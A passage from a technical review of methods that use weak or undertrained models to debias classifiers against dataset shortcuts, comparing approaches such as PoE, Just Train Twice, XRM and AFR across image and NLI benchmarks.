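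This need not contradict the practice of training a weak model on 2,000 examples, because the two experiments limited training differently. Hall and colleagues kept the number of parameter updates constant by training for more epochs on smaller sets. They trained for 500 epochs on the full CIFAR-100 training set and for 5,000 on their smallest set, which was a tenth of the size, or 5,000 images. Their network therefore had little data but ample time to memorise it. Utama and colleagues used each of their 2,000 examples three times, so their model was short of both data and training time. It also started from BERT's pre-training, which probably makes a shortcut such as word overlap easier to find in a small sample.

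The amplification study therefore suggests a limit on how often training repeats the same examples, more than a minimum number of examples. Some repetition makes an undertrained model confident enough to be useful, but with too much, the model might learn the quirks of the sample instead of the bias. The experiments cover only two-label image tasks, so they don't show where the limit is for language models.

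*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) derives related effects for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. The theory also suggests that some intermediate penalty or training time may avoid amplification. But the paper defines amplification differently, as a larger gap in test error between two groups when they share one model than when each has its own. This can happen without any shortcut in the data, so the agreement with the image experiments is only loose support for either kind of weak model.

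### Practical differences

| | Small model | Undertrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Often high after ordinary training | Low after one pass; rises with repetition |
| Memorisation | Limited by capacity | Avoided on examples outside its sample; otherwise depends on stopping in time |
| Relation to main model | Different architecture or size | Usually the same architecture and pre-training |
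| Stability on MNLI | Standard deviation of 0.1 points over six runs | 61–65% over ten runs, with one failed run |
| Extra computation on MNLI | About 4% | About 12% |
| Main settings to choose | Architecture and size | Number of examples, epochs or steps |

The undertrained models varied more between runs than the small model did, partly because each was trained on its own sample of the data, while every run of the small model used the whole training set. Averaging the predictions of several undertrained models might reduce this variation, but the averaged predictions would be less confident wherever the models disagree.

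The computation figures are rough estimates for a main model trained for three epochs. They assume that computation is proportional to the number of parameters and that training on an example takes three times as much computation as predicting its label. Training the undertrained model takes about half a percent of the computation of the main run. Using it to predict the labels of the other 390,000 examples takes more computation than training it, because it is a full-size network. The small model has to train on every example, but each step takes little computation. Both models' predictions can be stored and reused for every main model.

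Tuning can take more work than training either kind of model. Utama and colleagues searched 20 combinations of up to five epochs and up to 2,000 examples. The right choice differed between tasks, and QQP needed only 500 examples and four epochs. Using a small model avoids having to choose when to stop training, but researchers still have to find a suitable model. Park and colleagues think tuning the depth and learning rate of a shallow network could be more laborious than tuning the strength of their extra loss.

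An undertrained copy of the main model is likely to learn first the same shortcuts that the main model would, and these are the ones that need removing. A small model of a different design may learn other shortcuts, or be unable to represent the ones that matter. But a copy also shares the main model's knowledge. If pre-training has already taught the main model most of the task, a few hundred examples may be enough to bring that knowledge out, and the copy is then no longer weak. QQP needed only 500 examples, which is a mild sign of this. The problem is much greater for current large language models, which can often label NLI pairs from instructions alone. Training such a model less on the task would not make it depend on the dataset's shortcuts, while a two-layer network would still depend on them.

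## What else the weak model's successes and errors contain

A weak model, whether small or undertrained, gets some examples right for good reasons and others wrong because they are mislabelled or hard. Treating its correct answers as signs of bias and its errors as information about the task is therefore wrong for some examples.

### Correct answers that don't come from the bias

Reducing the influence of an example that the weak model gets right does little harm if the main model would also have solved it with the shortcut. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested whether this condition holds on MNLI and FEVER. They trained BERT-base in the ordinary way and compared it with two bias models, one a BERT that read only the hypothesis or the claim and the other a small BERT like the one Sanh and colleagues used. For each validation example that BERT-base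 and a bias model both got right, they removed one word at a time and recorded how much each model's logit for the correct label fell. They used the cosine similarity between the two models' lists of changes to measure how far the models relied on the same words.

Two annotators judged 1,000 examples by hand to set how low the similarity score had to be for two models to count as behaving differently. The score matched their judgements closely. On MNLI, BERT-base and the small model got the same 6,090 validation pairs right, but relied on different words in 1,973 of them (32%). The share was also 32% for the hypothesis-only model. On FEVER, the share was about a third for the claim-only model and close to half for the small model. In one MNLI pair, a bias model predicted contradiction mostly from the word "never", while BERT-base also used "worked" in the premise and the whole phrase "never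 worked" in the hypothesis.

Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that reducing the weight of such examples wastes training data. Their evidence is indirect, because they did not train a main model with the examples restored. They also concede that a main model using different words may be using a different bias.

Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, built the comparison into training. They measure each word's importance from the gradient of the model's output with respect to the word's embedding, multiplied by the embedding itself. The cosine similarity *ρ* between the two models' importance scores then decides how to mix PoE with ordinary cross-entropy. In the earlier notation, where *E* is the combined prediction and *M* the main model's, the loss is

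*−r · log E(y) − α(1 − r) · log M(y)*, where *r = ρ^(E(y)^β)*

When the weak model is certain and correct, *E(y)* is close to 1 and *r* is close to *ρ*, so the example gets mostly ordinary training if the two models rely on different words. If the combined prediction is badly wrong, the exponent is close to 0, *r* is close to 1 and the loss is almost pure PoE. At *m* = 0 and *w* = +4, plain PoE gave a gradient of −0.02. With *α* = *β* = 1, the values used for MNLI, and *r* treated as a constant, the gradient is −0.07 for a similarity of 0.9 and −0.35 for 0.3.

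They averaged six runs and re-ran the older methods themselves, because the published code gave results that differed significantly from the published figures.

| Loss | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.7% | 62.9% | 85.2% | 56.5% |
| PoE, small weak model | 81.1% | 68.0% | 80.1% | 62.7% |
| PoE with added cross-entropy, small weak model | 83.3% | 66.6% | 85.3% | 62.6% |
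| PoE with added cross-entropy, claim-only model | – | – | 86.1% | 65.2% |
| PoE guided by word importance | 82.8% | 68.1% | 85.5% | 67.0% |

On HANS, the method only matches plain PoE, but it recovers almost half of what PoE loses on MNLI. This supports the claim that some of the examples PoE down-weights are useful. The FEVER result is less certain. The new method used a claim-only bias model there, so it should be compared with the fourth row. Its gain on the symmetric set is then 1.8 points, and each method has a standard deviation of about two points.

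### Mislabelled and difficult examples among the errors

A weak model that follows the shortcut also appears to fail on bias-aligned examples that are mislabelled. These can easily outnumber the bias-conflicting examples. Suppose a two-label dataset has 9,500 bias-aligned and 500 bias-conflicting examples, judged by their true labels. A random share of the recorded labels is wrong, and the weak model follows the bias perfectly.

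| Wrong labels | Errors on mislabelled aligned examples | Errors on correctly labelled conflicting examples | Mislabelled share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 500 | 0% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |

Upweighting the weak model's errors also multiplies the mislabelled examples among them. If 5% of the labels are wrong and the main model trains on six copies of each example the weak model got wrong, as *Just Train Twice* does on MNLI, 19% of the enlarged dataset has a wrong label. With 50 copies, the share is 42%.

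An experiment in *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) suggests how label noise affects *Learning from Failure*. In its version of Coloured MNIST, the label contradicts the digit in 25% of the training images and matches the colour in 85%. In the test images, the colour usually indicates the wrong label. *Learning from Failure* reached 21.2% accuracy on them, compared with 14.5% for ordinary training and 72.1% for a network trained without the colour. Nam and colleagues had reached 74.0% with correct labels and a much stronger colour bias, although on a different test with ten classes. The noise also makes colour a better predictor of the label than the digit, which could also explain the failure.

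Jung, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, started from the resemblance between mislabelled and bias-conflicting examples, which suggests that a tool for finding one might also find the other. Their tool is self-influence, which estimates how much the loss on an example would rise if the model had trained without it. If *g* is the gradient of the example's loss and *H* the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, self-influence is

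*gᵀ H⁻¹ g*

If a photograph of a dog has the label "cat", training on the other photographs does not lead a model to predict that label. The model can fit the label only by training on that photograph, so the photograph's self-influence is high.

Self-influence worked badly when applied directly to biased image datasets. Jung and colleagues used it to select as many images as there were bias-conflicting ones, and in most cases fewer than 25% of the selected images were bias-conflicting. Their explanation is that bias-conflicting images still share features with the rest of their class. A seagull photographed in a desert lacks the usual sea background but looks like other seagulls, so a fully trained network can partly predict its label from what it learned from the others.

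To fix this, they train a network with generalised cross-entropy for only five epochs and then compute self-influence, before the network has learned much about the task. They do this with three networks, take the 100 highest-scoring images per class from each, and keep the images that all three select. Requiring agreement improved precision by 16% on average. They then briefly fine-tune a biased model on the selected images. On BFFHQ, where most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men, the highest-scoring images were clear counterexamples, such as boys and very elderly women.

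The repair separates bias-conflicting examples from ordinary ones, but probably not from mislabelled ones, because it stops the network from learning the core features that would distinguish a seagull in a desert from a photograph with the wrong label. Comparing an early score with a late one might help, since the seagull's label should become easier for the network to predict later in training, while a wrong label should not. Jung and colleagues did not test this.

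A correctly labelled example can also have a high loss because its core feature is hard to recognise. Fazla and Hashemi therefore give each example two scores, one for the difficulty of its spurious feature and one for the difficulty of its core feature. They first train a weak network and, after every epoch, set each example's weight to *exp(−loss / median loss)*. An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with three times that loss gets 0.05, so training concentrates on the examples the network already predicts well. They then freeze the weak network and train a second network against it with a loss that works like PoE. An example's average loss over the weak network's training is its spurious-feature score, and its average loss in the second network is its core-feature score.

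They checked the core score on Waterbirds by training another network on images of the birds alone. For the 100 images with the highest core scores, the two sets of scores had a cosine similarity of 0.918. They then used both the core and spurious scores to select a tenth of the training data, taking images with a difficult spurious feature first and filling the remaining places with images from across the range of core difficulty. Ordinary training on this tenth gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for class-balanced training on all the data, but average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. The selection doesn't remove mislabelled images. The weak network has a high loss on these, so they tend to join the group that the method samples first, and it samples that group without using the core score.

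### When the weak model learns the exceptions

The weak model's training set contains bias-conflicting examples, and the more the model learns from them, the less informative its errors become. Lee, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, measured this effect by removing some of these examples from the weak model's training set. The weak model trained with ordinary cross-entropy, and the main model still trained on all the data, weighted as in *Learning from Failure*. In each dataset, 1% of the examples conflicted with the bias. The table gives the main model's accuracy on unbiased test data. In Dogs and Cats, the biased feature is the animal's colour.

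| Aligned examples kept | Conflicting examples kept | Coloured MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs and Cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 58.5% | 62.1% | 53.1% |
| 100% | 60% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| 100% | 20% | 81.6% | 79.4% | 79.2% |
| 60% | 20% | 75.8% | 75.9% | 63.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 63.2% | 69.1% | 60.8% |

Removing four fifths of the conflicting examples raised accuracy by 17 to 26 points. The bottom row keeps a fifth of both kinds, much like training the weak model on a random sample, and accuracy was only five to eight points higher than with the full dataset. A small random sample gives the weak model fewer conflicting examples to learn, but also fewer examples of the bias.

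Since nobody knows in practice which examples conflict with the bias, Lee and colleagues detect them with a method they call BiasEnsemble. They train five networks from different random starting points for 500 steps each, using generalised cross-entropy. A network flags an example if it gives the right label a probability below 0.99. They leave examples flagged by at least three networks out of the weak model's training set, but still train the main model on them.

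| Dataset, 1% conflicting | *Learning from Failure* | Filtered by one network | Filtered by five | Conflicting examples that five networks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 76.8% | 79.5% | 81.2% | 1% |
| BFFHQ | 69.2% | 71.5% | 75.1% | 24% |
| Dogs and Cats | 71.7% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 10% |
| Photographs of actions | 70.2% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 51% |

Heat maps showed that networks with different starting points used different cues to the same bias. To recognise gender, for example, one relied mainly on the lips and another on the hair. A single network may therefore flag a bias-aligned face only because the face lacks the cue that network relies on. On BFFHQ, the committee of five networks missed the same share of conflicting faces as a single network, so its advantage came from wrongly flagging fewer aligned faces. It kept 92% of them, compared with 85% for the single network.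 Lee and colleagues report the best test accuracy reached in each run, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic.

Committees can also affect the main model directly. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council*, worry that a main model trained mostly on the weak model's errors will learn the shortcut in reverse. If a chest drain usually accompanies a collapsed lung, the errors are patients with only one of the two, and "no drain" predicts a collapsed lung among them. They therefore train the main model to agree with a committee of biased classifiers where the committee is right and to disagree where it is wrong. With *W* for the committee's probability for the right label and *M* for the main model's, the loss for two labels is

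*−W · log M − (1 − W) · log [M(1 − W) + W(1 − M)]*

They prove that if the committee has learned the bias and nothing else, the main model that minimises this loss follows the core feature. The proof is weaker support for the method than it seems, because if *W* is exactly 1 or 0, the loss reduces to *−log M*, which is ordinary cross-entropy, so ordinary training has the same optimum. The loss can differ from cross-entropy only where the committee is uncertain. Once *M* is close to 1, for instance, an example with *W* = 0.2 has four times the gradient of one with *W* = 0.8.

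### Several biases at once

The committee in BiasEnsemble combines several cues to one bias. When a dataset has separate biases, all the members may follow the strongest, just as the weak model in *Learning from Failure* followed the stronger of the two background colours. The two scores from Fazla and Hashemi do not solve this either, because one score has to represent all the spurious features together.

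A bias that is hard to detect in one network's internal features may be clearer in another's. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the weak model with several pre-trained networks, in a method called CHORD. For images, these include CLIP, trained on pictures with captions, and DINO, trained on pictures alone. In each network's features, CHORD marks an example as an outlier if it lies closer to the average of another class than to the average of its own. Each network thus yields a split of every class into typical and atypical members.

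Some splits will reflect harmless variation, so CHORD tests the splits in the main model's features. It shrinks the features in which the two parts of a class differ and keeps the outliers that then move closest to their own class. It generally gives more weight to examples that several networks propose. Finally, CHORD retrains the main model's last layer on equal numbers of typical examples and outliers.

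On CelebA, the full method reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, compared with 84.3% when the only split came from the main model's features. Accuracy fell to 75.3% when Li, Liu and colleagues replaced the pre-trained networks' splits with random ones of the same size, so the real splits contained useful information. On MNLI, the full method reached 75.3%, compared with 73.1% for the main model's features alone and 72.6% for *Just Train Twice*.

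The most direct test of several biases used CREMA-D, a set of recordings of actors expressing six emotions. Li, Liu and colleagues measured one model's worst-group accuracy with groups defined in five ways: by sex, race, two age bands, four age bands, and sex and race together. CHORD improved on ordinary training under all five definitions, raising the average from 59.6% to 67.0%. The largest gain was for four age bands, from 52.6% to 64.5%. Versions of group DRO, each trained with the labels for one definition, averaged between 55.2% and 60.6% over all five, but each had a single run and no tuning. Li, Liu and colleagues do not claim that CHORD identifies each bias separately. CHORD considers only examples that are outliers in the main model's own features, so it can miss a bias that doesn't make examples outliers.

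### What the training data cannot settle

Better detection cannot remove one limit. Without further assumptions, the training data do not determine which feature is the bias. Lin and colleagues show this with two features, the shape of a digit and its colour, each with two possible values. The label also has two values, and the training data contain these combinations:

| Label matches | Share of examples |
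|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Shape therefore predicts the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. Two different processes could have produced these data:

- Shape determines the label, with 25% noise. Colour is a bias that matched the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other.
- Colour determines the label, with 15% noise. Shape is a bias that matched the label 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other.

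If nobody recorded which half each example came from, the two datasets are identical. A weak model would learn the same thing from both, make the same errors and push the main model in the same direction, which would be wrong for one of the datasets. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, for any such dataset, another process with different core features could have generated the same data.

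They also trained models on both versions. The test data reversed whichever feature was the bias, so it matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Shape is the core feature | Colour is the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the core feature alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| *Learning from Failure* | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, told which half each example came from | 66.4% | 84.7% |

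EIIL uses a biased model to divide the data into artificial "environments" and then looks for features that predict equally well in each. It relied on shape in both cases, so it succeeded in one and failed in the other. *Learning from Failure* mostly relied on colour. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that support the same classifier in every environment, was the only method that did well in both cases, and it was given the missing information.

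Weak-model debiasing fills this gap by assuming that the feature a weak model learns is the bias, and only knowledge of the task can justify that assumption. Lin and colleagues recommend stating such assumptions openly. As an alternative, they infer the environments from extra information that often comes with the data, such as when or where each example was collected.

Swapping the task and the bias is a less severe test than Lin and colleagues' example. When Li, Liu and colleagues swapped hair colour and gender on CelebA, CHORD raised worst-group accuracy in both directions, from 47.2% to 89.1% for hair colour and from 87.2% to 96.0% for gender. But the swap changes the labels, so the two training sets are different, and in each the intended feature matches the label more reliably than the other feature does. A method can use that difference in reliability, which is absent from Lin and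 colleagues' example.

A small validation set known to be free of the bias can also supply the missing information. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) detects shortcuts by comparing the gradient of each training example with the average gradient on such a set. An example is suspect if the two gradients point in different directions, or if its own gradient comes mostly from the words of the final answer rather than the reasoning before it. The method reduces the weight of suspect examples and removes parts of their gradients.

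One of the three synthetic tasks is to decide whether *a* + *b* is at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether *a* is at least 5. In training, 70% of examples follow the shortcut and 30% follow the true rule. The validation set follows only the true rule. Averaged over the three tasks, accuracy on examples where the shortcut fails was 19.4% after ordinary training, 19.0% with *Just Train Twice*, 19.4% with *Learning from Failure* and 87.9% with the new method.

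The method's F1 score for identifying shortcut examples was 0.64. Removing the examples on which a model was most confident scored higher, at 0.69, but reached only 54.6% accuracy where the shortcut fails, so better detection does not explain the method's gain. The validation set probably matters more, since it shows which rule is the right one. Despite the paper's title, the model had only 3.2 million parameters and trained on 2,000 examples per task, so we don't yet know whether these gradient patterns also identify shortcuts in large language models.

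## Choosing how weak the model should be, and testing the result

Many weak-model methods use validation data that expose the bias to choose the weak model's size, training sample or stopping time, even when the training itself uses no information about the bias. Someone who knows the bias has to prepare those data.

### Settings chosen with and without group labels

Utama and colleagues used only the training data to choose their weak model's sample size and number of epochs. They required the model to reach 60% to 70% accuracy on unseen examples and to make more than 90% of its predictions with confidence above 0.9. They kept the challenge sets for the final evaluation.

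The rule is easy to apply, but its accuracy range is somewhat arbitrary. An accuracy of 60% to 70% is about halfway from guessing to perfect accuracy with three equally common labels, but only 20% to 40% of the way with two. The range also depends on an assumption about how well the bias predicts the label. On QQP, overlap features alone predict almost 80% of the training labels, so a weak model that had fully learned this shortcut would exceed the range. And a weak model with 65% accuracy falls within the range whether it relies on a shortcut or has learned part of the task.

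Liu and colleagues first tuned *Just Train Twice* on validation data with group labels. They then tuned it again using average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels, and did the same for two other methods that train without group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned with group labels | Waterbirds, tuned without | CelebA, tuned with group labels | CelebA, tuned without |
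|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| *Learning from Failure* | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| *Just Train Twice* | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

Ordinary training reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA, so all three methods did worse than no debiasing when tuned without group labels. The comparison slightly favours ordinary training, which Liu and colleagues had tuned with group labels. Tuning for average accuracy typically selected weaker regularisation and more epochs, which lets a weak model memorise the exceptions.

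*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) lists somewhat different figures for *Just Train Twice* but shows the same pattern. *Just Train Twice* averages 76.2% worst-group accuracy across Waterbirds, CelebA, MNLI and CivilComments with validation group labels, and 58.9% without them. Ordinary training without group labels averages 63.9%.

The method needs few labels. On Waterbirds, *Just Train Twice* still reached 86.9% when Liu and colleagues tuned it on a tenth of the validation set (119 images), but it fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, a twentieth of the validation set (993 photographs) was enough.

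Mixed capacity ensembles can be sensitive to their settings too. On VQA-CP, the accuracy of the version without the independence constraint depended heavily on the weight of the small model's own loss. In-distribution accuracy alone would be a poor guide to choosing that weight.

### Making the choice matter less

Pezeshki and colleagues object that anyone with a small group-labelled dataset could use it to retrain the last layer of an ordinary network, which already gives excellent worst-group accuracy. If so, there is little reason to use the labels to tune a weak model instead.

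Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, compared these two uses of the labels. Their own method, AFR, also retrains only the last layer, but uses group labels only for tuning:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, to convergence, on 80% of the training data.
2. Record the probability *p* that it gives to the right label for each example in the other 20%.
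3. Retrain the last layer on that 20%, with each example weighted in proportion to *β_y · exp(−γp)*.

The factor *β_y* is one divided by the number of examples with label *y*, which corrects for unequal label frequencies. A penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one. With *γ* = 4.4, an example the network gave a probability of 0.05 counts about 52 times as much as one with the same label that it gave 0.95. On Waterbirds, this *γ* gives the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight.

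AFR does not require choosing how weak the first model should be, because it uses a fully trained network's predictions on examples held out from training. The network has memorised the exceptions in its training data, but it still makes mistakes on bias-conflicting examples it has not seen. Utama and colleagues also used predictions on unseen examples, but from a network with very little training.

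On Waterbirds, AFR came close to its best worst-group accuracy when Qiu and colleagues tuned it with only five group-labelled examples. Retraining the last layer directly on those five examples gave lower accuracy than ordinary training. With more labels, direct retraining overtook AFR on CelebA. Five examples are hardly enough to identify the best settings, so AFR probably did well mainly because it tolerates poor ones. On Waterbirds, AFR improved on ordinary training for every *γ* from 0 to 30. Even *γ* = 0 helped, because the smallest group has the rarer label, which the factor *β_y* already gives more weight.

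When tuned on the full validation set, AFR had a worst-group accuracy of 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA, 73.4% on MNLI and 68.7% on CivilComments. On average, AFR took 6% longer than ordinary training, compared with 205% longer for *Just Train Twice*.

The CelebA result also points to a limit on reweighting. The group with the second-lowest accuracy is 14 times as large as the group with the lowest, so weights based on the network's errors go mostly to the larger group. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find the best weighting function for balancing the groups using only the label and the first network's predictions, but even this function could not balance them. With weights based on the true groups, retraining the last layer reached 86%. Methods that weight examples by their label and a weak model's prediction are therefore unlikely to close the gap through better tuning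 alone.

### Selection without group labels

Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, use the weak model a second time, to create substitute groups for validation. They usually begin with self-supervised learning, which trains a network on images without labels. They then freeze the network and train a linear classifier on its output to predict the labels. This linear probe is their weak model, which has little capacity and cannot easily memorise the training set.

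The main model starts from the same pre-trained network. During fine-tuning, its logit for label *k* becomes

*hₖ(x) + η · log P(k | b)*

where *hₖ(x)* is the main model's own logit, *b* is the label that the probe predicts for *x*, and *η* sets the strength of the correction. *P(k | b)* is an estimate of how common label *k* is among training examples for which the probe predicts *b*. At test time, they drop the added term.

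This closely resembles PoE, except that every example with the same probe prediction gets the same correction. If 90% of the photographs that the probe classifies as blond show blond people, the correction with *η* = 1 adds 2.2 to the logit difference in favour of "blond" for every photograph classified that way. PoE would add more for photographs on which the probe was more confident, including those on which it was overconfident.

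To choose the settings, they divide the validation set into cells by true label and probe prediction, so two labels give four cells. The cells where the label and prediction disagree stand in for the bias-conflicting groups. They select the model with the highest average accuracy over the cells or, when there are few labels, the highest accuracy in the worst cell.

This gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA, although the CelebA figure had a standard deviation of 3.7 points over five runs. Compared with *Just Train Twice* tuned with group labels, the Waterbirds result is about level and the CelebA result is higher. For Waterbirds, Tsirigotis and colleagues used a network already pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, because earlier methods had done the same.

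They also checked whether their validation score predicts accuracy on unbiased data. Across many settings on Corrupted CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.82 when the weak model was a linear probe and 0.69 when it was a network trained end to end on the labels. They think the end-to-end network can fit its training set completely, in which case the score measures little more than in-distribution accuracy. Using the same score to choose how long to train the probe is a weakness, because the probe defines the cells and changing it also changes the test.

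The method can still help when some groups are missing from the training data, but apparently for a different reason. Tsirigotis and colleagues made a dataset from photographs of a robot arm holding coloured objects. The task is to name the shape, and each shape appears in only some of the colours during training. With three colours per shape, accuracy on all combinations was 47.7% for ordinary training, 48.9% for *Just Train Twice* and 80.5% for their method. *Just Train Twice* has no training examples of the missing combinations to upweight. Supplying the true colours in place of the probe's predictions raised their method's accuracy much further, so the probe had not captured colour well. They attribute their method's improvement over ordinary training to pre-training.

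XRM, the method of Pezeshki and colleagues, selects its weak models by how many labels they overturn:

1. Split the training data at random and train twin networks, one on each half.
2. During training, replace an example's label with the prediction of the twin that does not train on it. Do this more often when that twin is more confident.
3. Choose the settings for which the most labels differ from the originals at the end.
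4. Mark an example as a likely exception if at least one twin misclassifies its original label.

If there are *K* labels and the other twin gives its prediction a probability of *p*, the probability of replacement is

*(p − 1/K) · K / (K − 1)*

With two labels, the probability of changing a label is 0 when the prediction's confidence *p* is 0.5, and 0.8 when *p* is 0.9. Predictions are close to random at the start of training, so few labels change. Later, one twin confidently predicts the label suggested by the shortcut for a bias-conflicting example, and the other then trains on that wrong label. Each twin thus strengthens the other's reliance on the shortcut, so training doesn't need to stop at a particular moment.

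The twins can mark validation examples in the same way, and these marks replace human group labels for both training and tuning. With group DRO as the second stage, worst-group accuracy over ten runs nearly matched the accuracy achieved with human labels.

| Dataset | Group DRO, class labels only | Group DRO, human group labels | Group DRO, XRM groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
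| CelebA | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| MNLI | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |

The result depends on the second stage. When Pezeshki and colleagues instead discarded examples until all groups were the same size, the XRM groups gave 77.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 87.1% for the human-labelled groups. On CivilComments, the XRM groups gave 44.6%, compared with 71.1%.

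Counting changed labels also favours weak models that find mislabelled examples. Pezeshki and colleagues mention that CrossSplit, a method for noisy data, treats the same kind of confident mistake on unseen examples as a sign of a wrong label. If a dataset has many wrong labels, XRM could therefore put the mislabelled examples in the same group as the exceptions.

Neither selection rule can show whether the easy feature is the bias. Pezeshki and colleagues tested XRM on four versions of Coloured MNIST. The versions differ in whether shape or colour is the core feature, and in which of the two better predicts the training label.

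| Core feature | Better predictor in training | Ordinary training | XRM with group DRO | Core feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Colour | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Shape | Shape | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Colour | Shape | 75% | 40% | 75% |
| Colour | Colour | 85% | 57% | 85% |

The top and bottom rows have indistinguishable training data, as do the two middle rows. Lin and colleagues had described this ambiguity. XRM helps when shape is the core feature and hurts when colour is. It does not need group labels, but its user still has to decide that the feature a network learns fastest is the wrong one.

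### Bias inside debiased models

Researchers usually judge a debiased model by its score on a challenge set. A higher score shows that its predictions follow the shortcut less often, but the model may still represent the shortcut internally. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested for this with probes. They trained a linear classifier on a model's internal representations of sentence pairs to detect a biased feature, such as whether the premise contains every word of the hypothesis.

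They measured how easily the probe could extract the feature by how much the probe's predictions compressed the answers. With two equally common answers, sending one without any other information takes one bit. If the probe's predictions reduce the average to a quarter of a bit, the compression is 4. The measure also counts the bits needed to learn the probe, so a feature scores higher if a probe can learn it from few examples.

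The table shows their results for BERT models trained on MNLI. "Overlap" means all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, and "subsequence" means they occur there as a sequence. The accuracies are for the non-entailed HANS pairs that target each shortcut.

| Weak model and loss | Compression, overlap | HANS, overlap | Compression, subsequence | HANS, subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
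| None, ordinary training | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Undertrained, confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 53.2% | 4.3 | 18.4% |
| Undertrained, debiased focal loss | 4.1 | 57.1% | 3.9 | 38.4% |
| Small, debiased focal loss | 4.8 | 75.3% | 4.6 | 45.9% |
| Small, PoE | 3.6 | 63.5% | 3.9 | 13.2% |

BERT had a compression of 1.9 on both features before any fine-tuning, so ordinary training already made them easier to extract. Debiasing with either kind of weak model made them easier still to extract. Compression rose further when Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened the debiasing by making the focal loss steeper.

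Confidence regularisation with an undertrained weak model and focal loss with a small one were exceptions on SNLI. They reduced compression for overlap from 4.6 to 4.2 and 4.1 respectively, but still improved accuracy on HANS. Mendelson and Belinkov also measured the correlation between gains in robustness and gains in compression for seven combinations of dataset and bias. Six of the correlations were positive, from 0.29 to 0.76, and the one for negation in MNLI was −0.26. Each covers only six to eight models, too few for any to be statistically significant on its own, so the direct comparison with ordinary training is better evidence.

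A model can represent a feature without using it to predict the label. The PoE optimum may explain why debiasing might strengthen the representation. Unless the shortcut cancels out exactly, the main model has to detect it to subtract the right amount of the weak model's prediction. Mendelson and Belinkov point out that retaining the feature is not necessarily bad, since negation matters to the meaning of a sentence. But their results show that a high HANS score doesn't mean a model has lost the information about word overlap.

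### Reliance on a different bias

In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) examined predictions instead of representations. They built six two-label tasks in which they controlled every relevant feature. Three use pairs of number sequences, and three use sentences that require knowledge of synonyms, logic or common sense. Each training set has two shortcuts. They debiased against the first, a particular token or phrase, but left the second, a match between parts of the two inputs, alone as if nobody had noticed it.

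Their main model was BERT. They supplied the probabilities that a model relying only on the targeted shortcut would give, rather than training a weak model. They measured reliance on a shortcut by how often the main model's predictions agreed with it. Since the shortcuts are independent of the true label in this measurement, 50% agreement means the shortcut has no influence. The table compares ordinary training with PoE, and its accuracy column is for test data without either shortcut.

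| Task | Agreement with targeted shortcut | Agreement with hidden shortcut | Accuracy without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 99% → 50% | 53% → 60% | 95% → 94% |
| Compare two sums | 98% → 50% | 61% → 63% | 83% → 81% |
| Test sums for certain factors | 98% → 50% | 69% → 99% | 50% → 50% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 90% → 50% | 75% → 100% | 68% → 70% |
| Logic | 85% → 50% | 64% → 75% | 100% → 94% |
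| Common sense | 92% → 48% | 73% → 100% | 50% → 51% |

The main model hardly improved at any of the six tasks, although a challenge set for the targeted shortcut would show a large improvement on all of them. On the three tasks that BERT had learned poorly or not at all, the main model switched almost entirely to the hidden shortcut. Removing one shortcut does not enable a model to learn a task that is too hard for it, and using another shortcut is then the easiest way to reduce the loss.

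Reweighting caused similar shifts. On the tasks about sums and logic, its shifts were larger than PoE's, and agreement with the hidden shortcut rose to 90%. Confidence regularisation caused smaller shifts and slightly reduced reliance on the hidden shortcut in three tasks, but on the common-sense task, agreement with the targeted shortcut was still 68%.

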